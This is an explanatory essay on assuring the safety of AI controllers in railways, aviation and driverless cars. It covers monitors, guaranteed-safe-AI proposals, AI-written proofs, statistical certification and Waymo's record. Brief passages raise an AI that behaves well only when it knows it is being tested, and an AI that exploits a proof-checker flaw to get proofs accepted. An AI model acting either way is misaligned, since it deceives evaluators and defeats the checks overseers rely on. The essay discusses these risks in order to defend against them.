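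Suppose the AI uses a camera to check the track and reports whether the train may proceed. To catch an error, the monitor would need separate information about whether someone is on the track, which the camera is there to provide. A false alarm is a right-side failure because the train brakes, but a missed person is a wrong-side failure, and the monitor receives the same "track clear" message as it would if the track were empty. The two-channel theorem does not help either, because it requires a backup that can make the system safe by itself.

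Radar could serve as a second sensor, but the safety claim would then depend on how well the radar detects people and how often the same conditions cause both sensors to fail. Changing the railway is sometimes easier. Line 14 in Paris has platform doors, and a switch can detect whether a door is closed, so the software does not have to recognise a person who has fallen onto the track at a station.

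Durand and colleagues describe an intermediate case, a camera system that locates the runway for a landing aircraft. The network does not move the controls, and conventional software limits and monitors its output. In their illustrative hazard analysis, failing to detect the runway counts as major instead of catastrophic, with an allowed probability of 10^-4 per approach. A monitor could compare the reported position with satellite navigation and a map, and reject a runway in the wrong place, but it could not detect a truck on the correct runway.

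### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend guarantees of this sort to AI in general, including systems far more capable than a dispatcher. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex. Their proposal has three components:

- The safety specification describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable.
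- The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them.
- The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

The certificate can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in an advanced system. Testers may miss a serious flaw. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. With better theory, the rate eventually fell below 0.4% per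 decade.

The Event-B work on New York's Flushing line already combined a specification, a world model and a prover. An AI dispatcher could fit into such a model because the model doesn't have to assume anything about the order in which requests arrive.

Researchers have also verified small control systems that include a neural network. In one set of competition problems, a network controls a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, and entrants try to prove or refute that the drone stays stable. The winner proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the other 12. The complete problem has six inputs and 275 parameters. Its world model is also a small network, trained to imitate the drone's motion, and the proof does not cover any difference between this model and a real drone.

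Critics doubt that world models can be extended much further. They point out that a proof concerns symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for people, weather or living cells. Developers of self-driving cars apply formal methods to parts of their systems, but cannot prove that a car will not crash. The problem is hardest in biology. One of the proposal's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order, and the verifier would have to limit the risk that it makes something harmful. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, that the biological models in such proposals would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

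Supporters reply that a world model can overstate the danger instead of being exact, just as a signalling engineer who does not know precisely how well a train brakes can assume poor braking. They also expect that AI will make formal models and proofs much less work to produce, so they think the past rarity of such proofs is a poor guide to the future. They argue that more powerful adversaries will make strong guarantees necessary.

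Pessimistic assumptions work well for braking, although in the 2024 Talerddig accident a train apparently braked worse than its designers had allowed for. They work less well for DNA, because a model that treated every unfamiliar sequence as dangerous would block most useful research, and relaxing it would require the missing biological knowledge. The argument from necessity is weaker still, because needing a guarantee does not make one possible. The railway examples suggest that guarantees are most realistic where engineers have already simplified the surroundings, with fixed tracks, a few permitted movements, and doors or fences to keep people out.

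### AI as a writer of proofs

The supporters' prediction about cost is starting to come true, because language models can now suggest contracts and loop invariants, and finding these is much of the work of proving a program.

*ConVer* (2026) describes a tool that works this way. On 11 test programs with loops or recursion, it completed seven proofs using the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 and six with each of two other models. Its developers had also managed seven by configuring it by hand. It could not complete four of the programs with any of the three models, because they needed complicated invariants that connected several functions. On 24 harder programs, the tool completed 42% without a language model and 62% with the best one. These figures probably understate what is now possible, because none of the three models was among the strongest of 2026 and more capable models did better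 on the harder programs. But the test programs are tiny compared with the 115,000 lines of B on Line 14.

AI can also write the verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition. It finished within 3% of the winner's score in the main track, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Nobody has proved Vibecheck itself correct, so the evidence that it works is that its answers agreed with those of other tools and its counterexamples were valid.

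Engineers do not have to trust an AI system that writes a proof, because a checker examines every step. But faults like those found in the Lean checker matter more when an AI system writes the proof. An honest engineer would not try to exploit them, but an AI system trained to get its proofs accepted might exploit one by chance and then keep doing so. Running a second, independently written checker on the same proof would be an easy precaution.

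If proofs cost less, companies could reasonably formally verify software that they now only test, including SIL 2 programs such as GEST on the Cambrian line.

Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for making AI itself safe. One of his reasons is that a developer that built only verified tools would be at a disadvantage against competitors with generally capable AI.

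The specification would remain the main source of doubt. In the earlier example, even a flawless proof from an AI system would raise the probability that the software is fault-free only from 0.94 to 0.95.

AI may help here too, by suggesting situations the engineers have overlooked, such as a train that rolls back after reporting its position. The engineers can then add a safety margin to the specification and have the AI redo the proof within hours. But someone still has to find out how far real trains roll in order to choose the margin.

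## What reliability can be claimed for AI from tests and operation

Software developed to strict standards has rarely caused an aircraft or train accident, while faulty sensors and human mistakes have contributed to many. One could argue that engineers who build an AI controller just as carefully can therefore claim similar reliability for it. Levy and Perl partly make this argument when they use aviation's record as a model for certifying AI.

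The claim about software holds only for code that departed from its requirements. Software that followed unsafe requirements contributed to the Warsaw accident and both 737 MAX crashes. The claim about sensors and people weakens the argument, because AI often takes over their work. For example, a network that detects obstacles on the track through a camera does part of the driver's former job. If it misses an obstacle, the controller has failed, whereas investigators would once have called the same miss human error.

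### How a trained network differs from a program

Aviation's methods depend on a specification, and nobody can write one for tasks such as recognising a person. For these tasks, engineers therefore cannot repeat the process that may explain aviation's safety record.

A trained network also makes errors even when nobody has made a mistake. Delseny and colleagues describe three sources of such errors. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent the right answer exactly. The training examples are only a sample of the inputs the network will receive. And the training procedure may not find the best available parameters. Engineers therefore expect some wrong answers and measure how often they occur, much as they do for a sensor.

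Very strong reliability claims rest mainly on the chance that the software has no faults at all. For a neural network with a known error rate, that chance is zero, so the worst-case bound of Strigini and Povyakalo gives no guarantee about future operation, however long the network has run without failure. The assessor needs direct evidence of how often the network's errors cause harm, or a separate safeguard that has some chance of being fault-free.

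But unlike random sensor failures, a network's errors are the same in every copy. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, points out that differences between human operators partly protect against a whole fleet failing at once. Suppose 1,000 cars pass a road closure, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of driving into it. If the drivers make independent mistakes, about one closure in ten will have a car drive into it. If the cars run identical networks and see identical scenes, all 1,000 will drive into one closure in 10,000. The average number of errors is the same, but the second pattern is harder to discover in testing and much worse when it happens. Real cars arrive at different times and angles, so their errors fall somewhere between these two cases.

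| | Sensor | Conventional program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What defines a correct output | The quantity it measures | The specification | Often only examples |
| Errors in normal use | Expected, within a tolerance | Not intended | Expected, at a rate measured on test data |
| Same error in every copy | Only from a design fault or shared conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Usual remedy | Replace or recalibrate it | Correct the faulty code | Retrain it, which may change other answers |

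An error rate that looks low on a test set can be too high for a controller. Lohn calculates that a classifier handling ten images a second must be right 99.999997% of the time to fail only once in 1,000 hours, and that failure rate meets only aviation's level D. The best image classifiers of 2020 were wrong on more than one image in ten. Today's are better, but even 99.9% accuracy would mean 36 errors an hour at ten images a second.

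Misclassifying one image need not cause an accident, because a car's camera records the same obstacle many times and the car can also use other sensors. If the errors were independent, a network with 99.9% accuracy would almost never miss an obstacle in all of ten successive images. But an obstacle that the network misses in one image will probably look much the same in the next. Estimating the vehicle's reliability therefore requires observing the vehicle as a whole.

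### How many miles are enough

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the formula for failure-free testing to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years at an average of 25 mph, day and night. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for the injury rate.

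These are minimum figures because they assume that nothing goes wrong. If the cars are good but imperfect, the test has to distinguish their death rate from human drivers'. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' true rate is 20% lower than human drivers', a fleet needs to drive over 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing an improvement at 95% confidence. If the rate is only 5% lower, the fleet needs 215 billion miles.

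A large improvement is much easier to demonstrate. If AI cut deaths by 80%, about 580 million miles would probably be enough, assuming deaths occur independently at a constant rate. Two or fewer deaths over that distance would show that the fleet was safer than the human average.

The human average also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. If a fleet takes decades to reach its target, human drivers may have become safer by then.

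The calculation also assumes that the cars and their use stay the same throughout. Strigini, quoted in Jones's mailing-list message *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), makes this point but agrees with the conclusion.

### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is about the shortest distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for assessing death rates. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most.

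| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The injury result is strong. The rate of 0.67 is based on about 180 crashes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.58 to 0.78. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes not reported to the police, but without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%. The airbag comparison, which has no such adjustment, shows 82% fewer crashes.

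The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, found a similar result in a separate check of about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. Crashes serious enough to report to the police were 68% less frequent overall, but only 35% less frequent in San Francisco, and 4% more frequent in Austin, where the sample was small. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind these figures, says researchers judged from the crash descriptions which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. The check was not fully independent, because the mileage came from Waymo.

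Human drivers in these comparisons include drunk, tired and distracted ones. Beating their average benefits the public, but it does not show that a Waymo car is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says comparing crash rates with such drivers is difficult because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

The record is inconclusive on deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison, and it does not list deaths separately. Even with no deaths, the mileage would fall just short of the 275 million miles required, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. That target is based on driving across the whole United States, including freeways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide for city streets.

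The 271.3 million miles driven are far too few to support a claim of 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. At an average of 25 mph, they take about 11 million hours. If the cars had suffered no catastrophic failure in that time, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence would be about 2.8 × 10^-7 per hour, nearly 300 times the aviation target. At the same speed, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10^-7 per hour, so a car could be safer than a human driver and still fall far short of the aviation target.

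The operational profile also limits the claim. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and none of the five areas has much snow. Driverless rides were available in 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Results from five areas are useful evidence about the other ten, but they cannot show how the cars handle types of road or weather not covered by the data.

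Waymo combines miles from many versions of its software and hardware. The MIT researcher Bryan Reimer says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that these constant changes make it hard to draw definite conclusions. Waymo replies that combining versions is normal in vehicle safety research, and that recent versions account for most of the miles. It uses separate tests and a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, to decide whether to release a new version.

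How serious this problem is depends on the claim. If a new version injures people as rarely as the old ones, about 1.7 million miles would probably be enough to show that it beats the human average, and Waymo's fleet drives that far in days. If a new version had 50% more injury crashes than the old one, it would still be much better than human drivers, but the fleet would need about 43 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the change. No version is likely to stay in service long enough to provide such evidence about deaths.

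### What the freeway suspension adds

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every market.

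It was the second such stop of the year. Potter reports that Waymo had paused freeway rides in May and filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones. The company made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not have changed its injury record even if that record had included freeways. They were like railway wrong-side failures that harmed nobody. Someone watching only the crash statistics would not have noticed the problem until a car hit a worker.

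One would also expect cars running identical software to enter the same closure, as these three did, although human drivers sometimes follow each other into closures. The failed correction matters more, because it gives an assessor less reason to trust the next repair.

Before Waymo's cars return, the DMV wants the company to show that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. To calculate a failure rate, an assessor needs to know how many closures the cars handled correctly as well as the number of incursions. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars mishandle fewer than one closure in 1,000 would take about 3,000 representative closures without an error. That is feasible on test tracks, in simulation or with specialists at the wheel, provided that the test closures vary as much as real ones.

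### Statistical certification before release

Some researchers want to estimate a network's failure probability before it enters service, without proving how it works internally. In 2023, Durand and colleagues proposed a way to do this for a camera system that finds the runway. The developers list every condition in which the system will operate and how often each occurs. A separate team keeps test images that the developers never see. A statistical tool then selects simulated landings that are likely to reveal failures and uses the results to estimate the overall failure probability.

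Showing by ordinary sampling that the system meets their example target of 10^-4 per approach, at 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 representative approaches without a miss, so the target is realistic. Choosing the tests cleverly can reduce the number. But the estimate depends on three assumptions:

- The list of conditions is complete and gives each its correct frequency.
- The simulator and test images represent real flights.
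- The network does not change after the test.

If developers forget low sun reflected from a wet runway, neither the test nor the calculated probability will include it.

In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed a more general scheme. A public authority would set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. A tool called RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) would then check whether the network met that limit:

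1. It takes one input, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies at random.
2. It runs the network on each copy and records the highest score given to a wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and rescales them if they do not.
4. It uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure.

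A related tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs of the same kind. Neither tool needs access to the network's parameters. On the small ACAS Xu networks, where an exact calculation is possible, RoMA's estimates differed from the exact values by less than 1%. RoMA took under 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact method.

The method is weak at estimating very small probabilities. On a normal curve, a probability of 10^-9 corresponds to a score about six standard deviations above the average, but 1,000 samples usually reach only a little beyond three, so the curve past that point is extrapolated. Suppose one altered picture in 10,000 makes the network fail in a different way. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such picture, so the curve may fit well and give 10^-9 when the true probability is 10^-4. Levy and Perl acknowledge that scores do not always follow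 a normal distribution, and mention language models given text with typing errors as an exception.

The averaging step also limits precision. The tool gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Keeping that difference below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million inputs. Keeping it below one in 10,000 takes 150 million, because the number of inputs grows with the square of the precision.

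The tool also starts only from inputs that the network classifies correctly, so it measures how stable the right answers are and leaves out people whom the network misses before any alteration. Random alterations also do not represent deliberate attacks, which Levy and Perl explicitly exclude. Their scheme could give regulators a useful measure of stability, but a certificate of 10^-9 from it would depend mostly on the assumed shape of a curve.

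### Regulators and standards bodies

Durand and colleagues describe an EASA roadmap for introducing AI that begins with assistance to crews, moves to human-machine cooperation between 2025 and 2030, and reaches full autonomy only after 2035. EASA's early guidance covers the first two stages. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for AI trustworthiness, which build on that guidance.

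The technical core is learning assurance, a counterpart to development assurance for conventional software. Developers must show that their data are correct and sufficiently complete, that they have looked for bias, and that the trained model performs well on new data. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean developed the idea into a W-shaped process. In the first half, developers train and check the model until its performance is good enough. In the second, they check that the version installed on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they trained.

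According to Durand and colleagues, EASA regards an estimated failure probability as necessary but not sufficient. Such an estimate is not required for conventional software, but requiring one makes sense for a network whose errors are partly statistical. However, the estimate can only be as good as the data behind it.

SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many aviation standards, chose to develop a joint standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. It concentrates on models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. Like DO-178C, it deals mainly with the development process. Rushby's question about how a good process leads to a low failure rate therefore also applies to this standard, and regulators do not yet have decades of safe service from such models to reassure them.

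Railways have gone less far, and their software standard still advises against AI at SIL 1 to 4. Driverless metros with platform doors need little detection of people on the track, but driverless trains on open lines need a system to watch the track in place of a driver. In Germany, a Siemens-led project called safe.trAIn worked from 2022 to 2024 on how to make a safety case for AI that detects obstacles in front of regional trains.

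General AI law does not set a target either. Levy and Perl point out that the EU's AI Act, the US risk management framework and the Council of Europe's AI convention all call for acceptable risk without specifying a numerical limit.

Another option is to treat AI like a human operator, who qualifies by passing tests and gaining supervised experience, and can lose a licence for poor performance. In 2020 Lohn thought this promising but not practical in the near term, because existing tests were designed for people. California's permits now work somewhat like this. The DMV restricted Waymo's permit because of what its cars did on the road. The comparison fails for a fleet, because a fault in the shared software may require every car to stop, whereas suspending one bad driver leaves the others working.

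### Who or what failed

The earlier accidents could be sorted partly by whether the code met its requirements. A trained network may have no requirement that says what it should do in a particular scene, only a statistical one, and a single accident can't show whether the network meets it.

Suppose a network must detect at least 99.99% of the people it passes, and it misses a track worker who is crouching at night. One miss is consistent with the requirement, which allows 500 misses if the fleet has passed five million people. If one in 1,000 of those people were crouching at night and the network missed one in 50 of them, that would be 100 misses, only a fifth of the number allowed. The network can therefore meet its requirement on average and still be dangerous to track workers, so this failure is a requirement error.

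Investigators can still apply the ATSB's test, under which something contributed if the accident would probably not have happened without it. If the network is frozen, they can replay the recorded camera images with one detail changed, such as the lighting or the worker's posture. Testing the effect of the training data is harder, because adding pictures of crouching workers and retraining may change many of the network's other answers, and random choices during training also affect the result. Investigators would have to train several networks with the extra pictures and several without, then compare the two groups.

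| Subject | What investigators could ask | What the answer could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | How many examples resembled the scene, and were their labels correct? | A gap or mistake in the data |
| Test results | How often did the network fail in similar scenes before release? | A known weakness that someone accepted or overlooked |
| Operating limits | Was the vehicle within its approved conditions, and could it detect when it was not? | Use outside the tested profile, or limits that were too wide |
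| Monitor | Did the monitor have separate information about the hazard, and did it act? | A missing or ineffective safeguard |
| Software version | Does the previous version handle the same recording correctly? | Harm from an update |
| Fleet | Had other vehicles met similar scenes, and what had the company done about it? | A warning that nobody acted on |

Answering these questions requires records that the developer has to keep from the start. Durand and colleagues recommend preserving the network's parameters and every version of the data and labels, along with training logs, hardware details and the starting values of random number generators. On the Cambrian line, overwritten logs left the cause of a conventional software failure uncertain. Without training records, the cause of an AI failure could be much more uncertain, because investigators can learn little from the code alone about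 why a network gives a particular answer.

The same questions apply to the freeway closures. A car might fail to detect the cones, detect them but not recognise a closure, rely on an old map, or follow a planning rule that permits the wrong route. Calling all four "AI failure" would hide the differences in how to fix them. More training data could fix the first, but the last would require an ordinary change to the rule.

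Blaming the network alone would also be too simple, because everyone involved knew it would sometimes be wrong. If one wrong answer could kill someone, investigators should ask who judged its error rate acceptable and why no other part of the system could stop the vehicle.
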